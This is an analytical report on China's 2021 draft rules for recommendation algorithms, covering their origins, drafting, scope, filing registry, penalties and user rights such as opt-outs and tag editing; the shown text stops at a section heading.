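# China's August 2021 draft rules on recommendation algorithms

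## What the draft was, where it came from and how it was consulted on

On 27 August 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content and data, published for comment a draft regulation on the algorithms that choose what people see on the internet. Its formal title was "Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions". The CAC proposed in 30 articles that online platforms should promote officially approved content, publish the basic principles of their algorithms, let users switch personalisation off, and stop using models that addict users. Other articles covered minors, shoppers and workers who take their orders from an app. Services able to sway public opinion would have to register their algorithms with the state. In the headline of *Beijing’s new algorithm laws are a global first*, Barrett (2021) also warned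 that the rules might not work. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts the resulting rules among the world's first major binding regulations on recommendation algorithms. He reports that Chinese policy advisers had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but it moved too slowly to be of use to them.

DigiChina, a Stanford-based project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, published an English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster the same day (*Translation*, 2021). Helen Toner was then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rogier Creemers taught modern China studies at Leiden, and Graham Webster edited DigiChina. Toner and Creemers also commented on the draft in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations*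 (2021), together with Paul Triolo of the Paulson Institute. All three commented before the rules had been enforced, so their remarks are better evidence of what the draft meant in context than of what it would do. Toner thought much of it was common sense, such as keeping user data secure. She was most interested in the measures written specifically for recommendation algorithms, though it was often unclear how these would apply. Creemers saw a new kind of control in the draft. Chinese censors had long removed content and propaganda offices had long produced it, and the CAC was now also regulating the order in which people see it.

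### How a recommender works

A recommender is a program that predicts how a person will respond to each of many items and puts the most promising ones first. In an article translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, a Chinese IT professional explains the principle with a die. Someone who throws an unfamiliar die expects a six one time in six, but after twenty sixes in a row suspects that the die is loaded and bets on another six. Platforms similarly revise their predictions about users based on their past behavior.

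A platform first logs which posts a user opened, liked or saved. It adds what it knows about the person, such as age, region, occupation, phone model and past purchases. Engineers call each of these items a feature, and an internet company generally holds thousands or tens of thousands of them on an ordinary user, many of which come from other companies. Together, the features make up the user model. Engineers also use them to derive labels called user tags. For example, a person's phone model and past purchases might yield the tag "considerable buying power". The system then scores every candidate item on the user's predicted response, such as a click or a minute of watching, and ranks the items by score.

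In the simplest design, linear regression, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the value of a feature, and each w is a weight the program has learned from past behaviour. In a made-up example, a "football fan" tag adds 0.3 to the score of the next football clip, and every football clip the user finished this week adds 0.1. For a user with the tag and four finished clips, the next clip scores 0.7. If the user deletes the tag, the score falls to 0.4, and football may well stay near the top of the feed. Toner made the same point about Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart: tags are a small part of what its algorithm uses, and what a person watches, and for how long, matters at least as much.

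Anyone can read the weights of a linear model, but much of the industry relies on deep learning, which passes the features through many layers of intermediate calculation. The intermediate values often correspond to nothing in the real world, and engineers often do not know why the model works. A company may therefore be unable to explain a ranking when a regulator asks.

### What a departmental rule can do

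China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services (2022)* (2022), an entry in an online collection of Chinese laws, lists the final rules as departmental rules. A departmental rule is a binding rule from a ministry-level body. It ranks below laws passed by the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet.

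The rank matters because it limits the fines. Creemers explained on the DigiChina panel that since 1996 ministries had been unable to set fines above 30,000 yuan (about $4,600) for business-related breaches of their own rules. The draft's fines ranged from 5,000 to 30,000 yuan, so the CAC had set the highest maximum it could. Creemers expected the ceiling to rise because China had just revised its Administrative Punishment Law, and the final rules do allow fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Either sum is negligible for companies with billions in turnover, but the CAC had other ways to hurt a platform and had used one of them three years earlier.

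### From Toutiao to the 2021 campaign

To find the draft's origins, Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, traced its key term, "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐), through Chinese state media. Between 2014 and 2016, the term and its close variant appeared once every couple of months, in passing, in business and technology stories. From late 2016 the articles multiplied. Many warned of risks, and several attacked the app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") by name. Toutiao, a personalised news feed from ByteDance, which later created TikTok, was by then the most popular news app in China.

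In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao simply matched users with what interested them, vulgar or not. He said he did not want to teach users values and that the app did not need an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's flagship newspaper, responded with an editorial that did not name Toutiao but argued that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. From 18 to 20 September 2017 the newspaper's website ran three articles, one a day, criticising recommendation algorithms. One blamed them for vulgar content, another for enclosing readers in an "information cocoon" of agreeable views, and the last for copyright abuses. The series ended with a call for better regulation.

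Officials followed in December 2017, when the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the company replaced its default social news channel with one devoted to the Party's "New Era". In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently banned Neihan Duanzi, a joke-sharing app also owned by ByteDance. Zhang apologised in public and promised algorithms better aligned with national values.

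According to Sheehan, the news app Toutiao provoked this reaction because no person chose the stories it featured. When a newspaper or website had featured an unwelcome story, the Party could always find the person responsible. Each Toutiao user's feed also reflected that user's interests instead of the Party's. This motive is inferred from timing and from the content of the editorials, though it is unusually plain in the editorials. Officials also had more ordinary complaints, including deceptive medical advertisements and near-pornographic posts. An employee of a different app told Sheehan that the team put more sexual content into users' feeds whenever monthly user numbers fell.

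Punishing companies one at a time left the algorithms themselves unregulated. Early in 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance, led in effect by a government think tank, to study the problem. The alliance's committee held workshops with the leading platforms and drafted a pledge for companies to respect users' right to choose. In December 2019 the CAC issued the Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, which sorted content into positive, negative and illegal. The provisions required platforms to use personalisation to present positive content and resist negative content. Platforms also had to intervene manually so that lists of "hot topics" and "top searches" showed politically desirable material.

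Much of the draft comes from this text. In Article 11 of DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), the CAC again required manual intervention and "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, hot searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. For harmful but lawful information, Article 9 referred providers back to the content-ecosystem rules. The 2019 rules had mentioned a user's right to make selections without defining it, and the draft's opt-out made that right more concrete.

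The pandemic then slowed the work. On 7 December 2020 the Party's Central Committee issued an outline of law-making tasks up to 2025, which named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a section on internet law. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, identifies it as the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on either. He credits the CAC with getting both topics into the outline, so the regulator was carrying out an instruction it had worked to obtain.

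The draft appeared during Beijing's campaign against China's largest technology companies. Triolo, on the DigiChina panel, placed it within that campaign and gave two causes. Alibaba and Tencent had spread into one business after another with little regulation, and their predatory practices had produced a backlash in the name of consumers. Xi Jinping had also begun to signal that technology companies must benefit society as well as make profits. On the consumer side, Reuters (2021) reported that the Chinese Consumer Association had accused internet companies earlier that year of misusing personal data and "bullying" people into purchases. State media named a further target, the fan clubs and talent agencies that manipulate popularity rankings. In Global Times' *China’s cyberspace regulator solicits public opinion on algorithm management* (2021), an industry analyst said the draft demanded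 human intervention partly because agencies were skilled at using algorithms to create hot topics.

Triolo's reading explains the timing and the clauses on prices and spending well. It cannot explain the clauses on content, which the CAC had largely written in December 2019, before the campaign began. The draft also had other sources. A 2020 magazine exposé of food delivery work prompted the clause on dispatch algorithms, and the Personal Information Protection Law, which the legislature passed a week before the draft was released, was one of the draft's stated legal bases.

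### Drafting and comment

Most of the drafting happened in private. Sheehan reconstructed the process partly from conversations with advisers who took part. The CAC knows how to control online content but has fewer specialists in the law and engineering of algorithms, so it consults outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation, and may ask some of them to draft passages. During the drafting of these rules, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. The bureau in charge appears to have been the CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law. The CAC does not name the drafters, so Sheehan infers the responsible bureau from the office that receives public comments.

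The bureau's text goes first to the CAC's other bureaus and then to other ministries. The CAC publishes a draft only after both rounds. It then revises the draft in response to public comments and sends it to the ministries again. Some ministries may become co-signatories at this point, as three did here.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 August 2021 | The CAC publishes the draft |
| 17 September 2021 | Nine Party and state departments issue guiding opinions on algorithms |
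| 26 September 2021 | The comment period ends |
| 16 November 2021 | A CAC office meeting adopts the revised text |
| 31 December 2021 | The heads of the four authorities sign it |
| 4 January 2022 | The CAC announces the final rules |
| 1 March 2022 | The final rules take effect |

The adoption and signature dates come from the official order, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021). According to the order, the three other authorities agreed to the text, but it gives no date for this. The CAC seems to have hoped to move faster. The last article of its draft gave 2021 as the year of entry into force and left the month and day blank.

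Almost nothing is known about what the public told the CAC during those thirty days. No count or summary of the comments has come to light, nor has any submission on this draft from a company, trade body or scholar. This is a little surprising, because some organisations do publish their comments. The US-China Business Council, a trade body with more than 250 member companies, published its comments to the CAC on another draft as *USCBC Comments on the Draft Revised Cybersecurity Review Measures*. In December 2021 it objected to a further set of draft measures, parts of which it said far exceeded existing law. It may have written privately about the algorithm rules, or not at all. Chinese platforms had met the regulator's advisers in workshops since 2019 and had less need to comment publicly.

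The CAC gave its reasons for having rules when the final version came out. A Chinese legal commentary, also available in translation at CSIS, quotes the official explanation that algorithmic discrimination, overcharging of regular customers and induced addiction were disturbing the social and market order and challenging "ideological security". The quoted passage does not cover which comments the CAC accepted or rejected.

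Nine days before the comment period ended, the CAC and eight other departments, including the Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Science and Technology, signed the guiding opinions that appear in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). They gave themselves about three years to build a system of algorithm governance with filing, security assessment, and grading of algorithms by risk. All three measures were in the draft still open for comment, so it is hard to believe that its broad design could still change. The departments also wanted companies to set up reviews of science and technology ethics, which were missing from the draft's list of management systems in Article 7 but were added in the final version.

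Documents trace that change to the ministries, but explanations for the others are guesswork of varying quality. The final rules contain a new article against monopolistic conduct. Webster, who lists the changes in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), thought it likely reflected the addition of the market regulator as a co-signatory, and Sheehan thinks so too. The final rules also made concessions to providers. Article 12 of the draft obliged them to vary what they show and make their ranking rules easier to understand, while the final version only encourages them to. Providers also have ten working days to update a filing, up from five. Companies would have asked for these concessions, but so might the industry ministry, which read the text in the same weeks. Without the comments or the ministries' notes, outsiders cannot tell who prompted the concessions.

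Article 17 of the draft already required platforms to safeguard the rights and interests of the workers they dispatch, although Sheehan at one point lists worker protection among the additions made after the draft.

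## Which services were covered, and what they owed the state

Article 2 of the CAC's draft applied the rules to anyone using "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China. It listed five kinds of algorithm under that term: generating or synthesising, personalised pushing, ranking and selecting, search filtering, and dispatching. This is much broader than what engineers mean by a recommender. Because the list included dispatching, the rules also reached delivery riders. The list ends in 等 ("and other such"), which leaves room for other kinds of algorithm.

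### Five test cases

A short-video feed such as Douyin's is clearly personalised pushing. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI regulation by the law firm Han Kun (2026), lists short video, news feeds, search ranking and shopping recommendations among the services the final rules cover.

A trending list that is the same for everyone is less obvious, because nobody has personalised it. The microblogging platform Weibo described its "hot search" list in a public filing, which Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, summarise. In symbols:

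popularity = (searches + discussion + dissemination) × interaction rate

The draft rules cover the list under "ranking and selecting". A law on personalisation alone would not, because the formula doesn't depend on who is viewing the list.

Algorithms that dispatch delivery workers fit the draft's wording badly. Article 2 covered algorithms that provide users with "information content" (信息内容), a phrase that does not naturally describe a delivery order. The clause on dispatch work showed that the CAC meant to include such systems anyway. The final rules say simply "information" (信息), which fits better. The CAC still treats dispatch systems as part of its remit. In January 2026 it issued a trial list of forbidden practices for delivery, ride-hailing and similar platforms, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026).

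Text generators were a minor concern in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. A commentary in The Diplomat that September gave games, virtual environments and virtual meetings as examples of the "generative or synthetic" type. The draft's wording still clearly covers a public chatbot, but not a model that a company uses only among its own staff, because the company is not offering an internet information service.

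Whether the draft covered a government body depended on whether that body offered an information service to the public. Most of the algorithms the state uses to judge its citizens fall outside that description. The draft would not apply, for example, to a program a tax office used to choose whom to audit. Creemers, on the DigiChina panel, said the draft was not intended to address the use of algorithms by government bodies. He saw the same pattern in the Personal Information Protection Law, which gave people rights against companies but avoided strong enforceable rights against the state. Yet Article 2 contains no exemption for state bodies as such, and some of them file today. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of generative AI filings up to November 2025, found central and local government bodies, state media and public hospitals among the developers and users of registered models.

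### What platforms had to promote, label and leave alone

Article 6 required providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting material in line with official views. The draft did not define either term. Article 11 applied the same duty to front pages, trending lists and other prominent places.

An engineer could comply by adding a term to the ranking score that raises approved material and lowers vulgar material, or an editor could pin an item to the top. A later industry standard gives a better idea of what platforms and regulators think the duty involves. *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (Internet Society of China, 2025) uses the five legal types as its definition of a recommendation algorithm. A government think tank drafted the standard with companies including Alibaba,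 the video app Kuaishou, and the operators of Meituan and Didi. It took effect on 24 December 2025 and is not itself law. Under the standard, platforms should identify good, compliant content and recommend it more strongly. Social media and search companies should filter their trending lists, lower the popularity of reported items once staff have confirmed a problem, and have people monitor the results. The filter should remove illegal content and anything described in policy documents as unsuitable for large-scale publicity.

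That last category illustrates Creemers's point that the draft regulated prominence. A lawful post can stay online and still be barred from the trending list. He thought regulators needed this power because the internet had made information so abundant that selection mattered more than before. He slightly overstated the case when he wrote that the CAC had not explicitly addressed the matter until then, since its 2019 content rules already covered trending lists, though the draft was the first text devoted to the matter.

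Article 9 required providers that found unlabelled synthetic content to label it before letting it spread further. Providers also had to stop the spread of unlawful information, delete it, keep records and report it to the CAC. They also had to maintain "feature databases" for recognising unlawful and harmful material. The Chinese term, 特征库, refers here to a library of telltale signs of forbidden content, much like the signature files of antivirus software. The Diplomat's commentary seems to misread the requirement as a demand for a complete record of a recommender's inputs, and objects that such inputs change constantly.

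Article 13 barred fake accounts, fake likes, comments and reshares, and the manipulation of topic lists, search results and hot searches. This is in tension with Article 11, which required manual intervention. If Weibo's staff moved a story about a space launch into the hot searches, they would be following Article 11 but also controlling hot searches, which Article 13 forbade. The Chinese text can be read as banning such interference only where the provider uses it to favour itself, compete improperly, sway public opinion or evade supervision. On that reading, platforms could promote what officials want, but they would be relying on the regulator's view of their motives. The Diplomat's commentary argued that new content can also become influential without manipulation, and that hard law is a poor tool for controlling that.

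The final rules tightened the news provisions by adding Article 13, which requires online news providers to hold a licence, forbids them to generate fake news, and lets them carry news only from outlets on a state-approved list. Webster, in his notes to DigiChina's translation, draws a parallel with 2019 rules on online audio and video. Sheehan reports that running a news platform without a permit was already one of the Beijing regulator's complaints against Toutiao in December 2017.

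Article 12 names two ordinary engineering techniques. One is removing duplicates (去重), so that a user does not see the same clip five times. DigiChina's English translation calls this "de-weighting", which suggests something else. The other is scattering, or spacing similar items apart. The draft required services to use these techniques and attached a fine to the article, but the final rules only encourage their use and attach no penalty.

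### Filing, step by step

In Article 19, the CAC promised to grade providers by their power over public opinion, the type of content, the number of users, the sensitivity of the data, and how far the algorithm interferes with what users do. Creemers compared this to China's existing graded scheme for protecting computer networks. Neither the draft nor the final rules set out the grades or their consequences. The distinction used in practice has been simpler, based on whether a service must file.

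A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties or social mobilization capability". Neither text defines the phrase. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *A Review of the Dilemma Faced by Algorithmic Recommendation Service Regarding Filing Obligations*, notes that companies have to use the definition in the CAC's 2018 provisions on security assessment. Those provisions cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs, including any of these attached to another service. They also cover any other service that lets the public express opinions or can move people to particular actions. A shopping app with livestreams therefore seems to qualify. Filings have also come from a broad range of services in practice. Sheehan found some from the delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me and from apps offering parenting tips.

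The provider fills in an online form with its name, the form of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. The CAC or its provincial office issues a filing number and publishes the entry if the documents are complete, and otherwise refuses and explains why. The provider displays the number, with a link, on its website or app. It must also carry out a security assessment and give inspectors technical help and data when they ask.

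| Step | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| File a new service | Within 10 working days of launch | Same |
| Official decision | Within 30 working days | Same |
| Update a changed filing | Within 5 working days | Within 10 working days |
| Deregister a closing service | 30 working days before closing | Within 20 working days after closing |
| Keep logs | At least six months | "According to law", no period given |

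The Chinese draft required providers to deregister "30 working days before" (三十个工作日前) ceasing services, but DigiChina's English version translates this as within 30 working days "of ceasing services". The CAC first asked for about six weeks' notice before a closure and later accepted notice afterward, a larger concession than the English suggests.

The Cybersecurity Law already required companies to keep network logs for at least six months, so the change to the log rule matters less than it appears to. But the draft specifically named logs of the recommendation service, while the official text of the final rules refers only to network logs, which gives inspectors a weaker claim to records of what an algorithm showed people.

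### How the registry grew

Chinese authorities have long kept registers of things like construction projects and books. In 2016, the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a register of algorithms after a student died following a bogus treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. He argued that without one, nobody could tell whether Baidu had altered its results for money.

The CAC published the first thirty filings in August 2022. Each was usually a single page with six short answers. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could more or less have guessed Weibo's formula. But they worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies privately tell the CAC much more. Companies must name every training dataset and its source, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. They do not appear to hand over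 code. It is unclear whether officials can use what they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors when explaining their algorithms to the CAC at a meeting.

Regulators then used the registry to govern generative AI. Rules on synthetic media, in force from January 2023, extended filing to companies that supply the technology behind a service. The generative AI measures of July 2023 referred providers to the filing procedure in the recommendation rules. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that two procedures had developed in parallel. The original algorithm filing is largely a formality. Officials usually demand a second filing for a public chatbot. For this filing, the company opens test accounts and may have to retrain the model several times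 before officials are satisfied.

This largely settles a dispute between two scholars Bit Wise quotes. Angela Huyue Zhang described the system as mere registration, while Sheehan thought regulators were treating it more like a licence. Sheehan is right about public chatbots, since officials can keep them offline. Zhang's description is better for ordinary recommenders, which their owners may launch first and file ten working days later.

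Counts of the registry vary because they cover different parts of it. In April 2025 Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* used a spreadsheet that the consultancy Trivium had compiled for *Seeking the next DeepSeek* to count 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies, with 250 to 300 more arriving each month. By November Qian had more than 6,000 records. The CAC's totals for the stricter model filing are much smaller, at 190 in August 2024 and 748 at the end of 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports the latter total, along with 435 applications that local offices had registered by then because they run on a filed model. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 services and 46 applications for January and February 2026, which brings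 the totals to 796 and 481. All these figures concern generative AI. The CAC lists recommendation algorithms separately, so the figures indicate little about how many recommenders it has on file.

Qian's data also show that practice has moved away from the rules. A filing for generative AI typically takes two to five months, rather than the 30 working days in the rules. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are very different models but share one entry, and few developers have refiled after an update. The duty to report changes does little to prompt refiling, because it applies only to the information in the filing. A company could retrain a recommender every night without having to change a description as general as Weibo's.

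Some local governments pay companies to file. Between 2023 and 2025, Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its top reward for AI model filings from 2 million to 5 million yuan. The new top reward is fifty times the largest fine in the final rules. Qian warns against treating the number of filings as a measure of innovation.

Chinese scholars still disagree about the legal nature of a filing, and Liu Tianlong sorts them into four camps. The first regards filing as a licence, without which a service may not operate. The second sees it as an official confirmation that users can rely on, and the third as only a notice to the government. Liu and the fourth camp consider it an administrative "factual act", in which officials collect and store information without changing anyone's rights. On this view, a filing number doesn't protect a company if its algorithm later causes harm. This fits the text of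 the recommendation rules well, since the CAC checks only whether the papers are complete. But Liu also recommends strict approval before launch, which would make filing very like a licence and sits uneasily with Liu's own argument. Liu's complaint about disclosure is stronger. Providers largely choose what to publish, so the public learns too little to judge how an algorithm affects it.

### Penalties and the authorities behind them

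The draft left enforcement to the CAC and its local offices. The final rules were also signed by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the police ministry, and the market regulator, which handles competition and consumer cases. The CAC coordinates, and the other three supervise within their own fields and may issue penalties.

Both versions divide breaches into two classes. In the first, the regulator punishes the provider directly under the rules. It starts by issuing a warning or public criticism and ordering the provider to fix the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator suspends updates to the service and fines the provider. In the draft, this class covered breaches of most of the technical duties, including those on labels, trending lists, fake engagement and the display of filing numbers. Failing to file, or filing false information, carried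 the same fine under a separate article.

For the second class, the rules set no penalty of their own and refer the regulator to other laws and regulations. In the draft, this class covered unlawful content, minors, workers, prices and security assessments. The penalties are not necessarily milder. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, for example, a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its annual turnover for a grave breach. But a referral only works if another law sets a penalty, and it is hard to think of one that sets a fine for promoting too little "positive energy".

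The direct fine rose from 5,000–30,000 yuan in the draft to 10,000–100,000 yuan in the final rules, under a new legal ceiling. The revised Administrative Punishment Law, in force since 15 July 2021, lets ministries set fines in their rules but leaves the ceiling to the State Council. The State Council did not announce a new ceiling until that November, in a notice on implementing the law: 100,000 yuan in general, and 200,000 where a breach has harmed life and health or financial security. The CAC adopted its revised text the same month and again set the maximum fine at the general ceiling. Creemers's objection that the fine is trivial still applies. A company with 10 billion yuan in annual revenue takes in 100,000 yuan about every five minutes, so a suspension of updates would usually hurt it far more.

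The ceiling on fines applies only to departmental rules, so a State Council regulation could carry much larger fines. In July 2026 the CAC proposed rewriting the State Council regulation on internet information services, one of the 2021 draft's legal bases. According to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), the text would grow from 27 articles to 94 and bring two decades of piecemeal platform rules into one framework. Mok (2026), in *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*, notes a requirement for continuous checks on users' account information.

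Between the draft and the final rules, enforcement of the duty to promote approved content on front pages changed from direct fines to referral, while enforcement of the opt-out changed from referral to direct fines. Article 13 of the draft already barred providers from using algorithms for "self-preferencing" and "improper competition", but accounts of the final rules often get this wrong, and Webster and Sheehan both list the competition clause as an addition. In the final rules, the CAC and its co-signatories moved competition into a separate Article 15, added monopolistic conduct and unreasonable restrictions on other providers, and dropped the word "self-preferencing" (自我优待).

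If a shopping platform ranked its own brand of headphones above better-selling rivals, a regulator could have treated this as self-preferencing under the draft and fined the platform up to 30,000 yuan. Under the final rules, the regulator has to show that the ranking is monopolistic or improper competition, and the penalty comes from competition law. For a dominant platform, that could mean a fine based on turnover. A smaller platform may have benefited from the change, because the final rules no longer explicitly mention self-preferencing.

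## Switching off recommendations, editing tags and asking for reasons

Articles 14 and 15 of the CAC's draft set out what providers owed their users. Providers would have to tell users that an algorithm was choosing for them and roughly how it worked. Users could opt out of personalisation, edit the tags a platform had attached to them, and demand an explanation and a remedy if an algorithm seriously affected them. Articles 16 and 17 of the final rules kept these four entitlements but changed three of them. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) gives the draft wording in English, and Creemers and Webster's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) gives the final wording.

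| Entitlement | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell users clearly about the algorithm; publish its basic principles, purposes and operational mechanisms | Same, but only the "main" operational mechanisms |
| Opt-out | An option that does not target personal characteristics, or a convenient switch | Same wording |
| Tags | Users may choose, revise or delete tags | Users may choose or delete tags aimed at their personal characteristics |
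| Explanation | Users who believe an algorithm has a major influence on their rights and interests may demand an explanation and a remedy | Providers whose algorithms have such an influence must explain and bear liability "according to law" |

The notice requirement was the easiest of the four to satisfy. A provider had to announce the algorithm "in a clear manner" but could publish its workings "in a suitable manner", so it could announce the algorithm in a pop-up and describe it on a help page. The word "main" in the final version lets companies leave out minor mechanisms. ChinaTalk's *Is China showing us the way in regulating algorithms?* asked whether companies would have to update their disclosures every time a self-adjusting model changed. The final wording makes this less of a concern, because a model that retrains overnight usually keeps the same main mechanisms.

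However, a lawful notice can be very general. In Chen's *抖音凭什么管好算法？* (2026), an interview on the business news site Huxiu, a Douyin employee said that a video's reach depends on user behaviour, safety checks, recommendation targets, content quality, value orientation, manual rules and business decisions. A notice listing those seven factors would probably satisfy the rules, but nobody could tell from it why a particular video had appeared.

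### An option or a switch

Providers must offer one of two opt-outs, and they choose which. The first is results that do not target the user's personal characteristics, though an algorithm can still rank them, as it does for Weibo's trending list. The second is a convenient switch for turning algorithmic recommendation off. When a user turns it off, the provider must "immediately cease providing related services". In the Chinese text, the word "convenient" (便捷) applies only to the switch. On a strict reading, a company could place the non-personal option several menus deep and still comply with this article.

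The duty to cease makes sense for a video feed. The provider stops recommending clips, and the user can still search for videos or watch followed accounts in date order. Read literally, the duty might also rule out date order, which is a kind of ranking. "Related services" might even mean the whole app, since Article 2 defines an algorithmic recommendation service as an internet service that uses such algorithms. A regulator is very unlikely to want either result.

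A search engine has no such fallback, because search filtering is itself one of the five kinds of algorithmic recommendation. A user who switched it off would get a blank page, so the company would have to choose the non-personal option and show the same results to everyone who types the same words. Even this is difficult when someone in Chengdu searches for a pharmacy and wants one nearby. Neither version of the rules defines "personal characteristics", so it is unclear whether the company may use the person's location.

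Creemers noted on the DigiChina panel that the draft also covered ride-hailing. A passenger who switched off the dispatch algorithm would get no car. With the non-personal option, the company could send the nearest driver and ignore the passenger's phone model and past spending. That option works only if the pick-up point counts as part of the request rather than a personal characteristic.

### Earlier opt-outs and advance consent

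The opt-out in the CAC's draft had precedents in Chinese law. A Chinese legal commentary translated by CSIS names two statutes that already required an option free of personal targeting. Under Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, businesses that tailor a consumer's search results for goods or services to that person's interests and buying habits must also offer results that do not target personal characteristics. In an interview quoted by ChinaTalk, Creemers described a 2019 consumer law as giving people a switch wherever a service relied on algorithms. If he meant the E-Commerce Law, he overstated its scope, since Article 18 covers only shopping searches and does not mention a switch.

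Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law covers all automated pushing of information and marketing to individuals, and lets companies choose between offering a non-personal option and a convenient way to refuse. The CAC's draft, published a week after the law passed, closely follows the wording of this choice. The CAC extended it to ranking, search filtering and dispatching, and added the duty to stop immediately and the control over tags. Article 24 also lets people refuse a decision that has a major effect on them if a company made it by automated means alone, as when an app turns down a loan application. The draft let users ask for reasons and a remedy but gave them no right to refuse.

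The final rules added direct fines for breaching the duty to explain or the opt-out requirement, but regulators may impose these fines only where no law or State Council regulation already covers the breach. For a personalised news feed, they would presumably turn first to the Personal Information Protection Law, which carries much larger fines.

Both statutes and the CAC's rules leave personalisation on until the user objects. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, published in Chinese in March 2022, the IT professional Xiong Jie suggests a system of advance consent, modelled on Europe, where websites must ask before they record visitors' information with cookies. Personalisation would then stay off until the user agreed, which would give companies a reason to make the choice easy to find. But a consent screen could easily go unread. ChinaTalk questions how many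 people read an app's long terms and conditions before clicking "accept".

### What deleting a tag changes

Editing tags can achieve only a limited amount because, as Toner pointed out, they are a small part of Douyin's algorithm. She also found it unclear how Douyin could show users the rest concisely, even if it wanted to. TikTok already let people download their data, but they received a spreadsheet with thousands of rows of video IDs and watch times.

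Deleting a tag can change little in a whole feed. For example, a platform that has tagged a user "cooking fan" might give each clip points for matching the tag, for resembling what the user has watched, and for general popularity.

| Clip | Tag | Watch history | Popularity | Full score | Tag deleted | No personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle recipe | 5 | 60 | 10 | 75 (1st) | 70 (1st) | 10 (5th) |
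| Knife sharpening | 5 | 48 | 12 | 65 (2nd) | 60 (2nd) | 12 (4th) |
| Street food tour | 5 | 41 | 17 | 63 (3rd) | 58 (4th) | 17 (3rd) |
| Cat video | 0 | 29 | 30 | 59 (4th) | 59 (3rd) | 30 (2nd) |
| Concert clip | 0 | 5 | 35 | 40 (5th) | 40 (5th) | 35 (1st) |

Deleting the tag only moves the cat video above the street food tour, while opting out of personalisation reverses the whole list. Tag control would be more useful on a service that relied heavily on tags and little on watch history, but users cannot tell how much a service relies on each.

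A deleted tag may also be recreated. The CSIS commentary points out that user tags differ from personal information. A platform that deletes the tag "considerable buying power" but keeps records of the person's phone model and purchases can infer the tag again. Neither version of the rules expressly forbids this.

A large field experiment supports Toner's view that viewing behaviour matters. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get people to bed by showing them clips of celebrities urging them to rest. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. According to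 the researchers, the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content, learned from their reactions to the clips that they liked it, and kept recommending more. The experiment did not involve deleting tags, so it does not measure how much tags contribute.

The final rules no longer let users revise their tags. According to ChinaTalk, the CAC probably dropped this option because it would be hard to implement. The change matters little for interests, since a user can delete "football" and choose "tennis", but it matters more for facts. If a platform wrongly tags someone as over 60, that person can delete the tag but must rely on the Personal Information Protection Law for a right to correct the underlying error.

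Article 10 of the draft banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final rules do not. In his notes to the translation, Webster calls this the removal of explicit protection against discrimination. The CSIS commentary defends the change, arguing that the deleted words were vague and elastic and that the remaining ban, on tags made from keywords for unlawful or harmful information, is easier to apply. This is an outside commentator's reasoning, not the CAC's.

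The words were vague, but removing them left a gap. Suppose a recruitment app tags women in their late twenties as "likely to have children soon" and shows them fewer management jobs. Under the draft, a regulator could have punished the company for the tag itself. The tag contains no obviously unlawful or harmful keyword, so under the final rules the regulator would need employment law or some other statute. Article 4 still requires fairness, but breaching it carries no penalty. The women could delete the tag, but only if the app showed it to them. The separate ban on unreasonable price differences survived, but it would not help them. Removing the words is also odd because the CAC listed algorithmic discrimination first among the problems that made the rules necessary.

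### Asking for reasons

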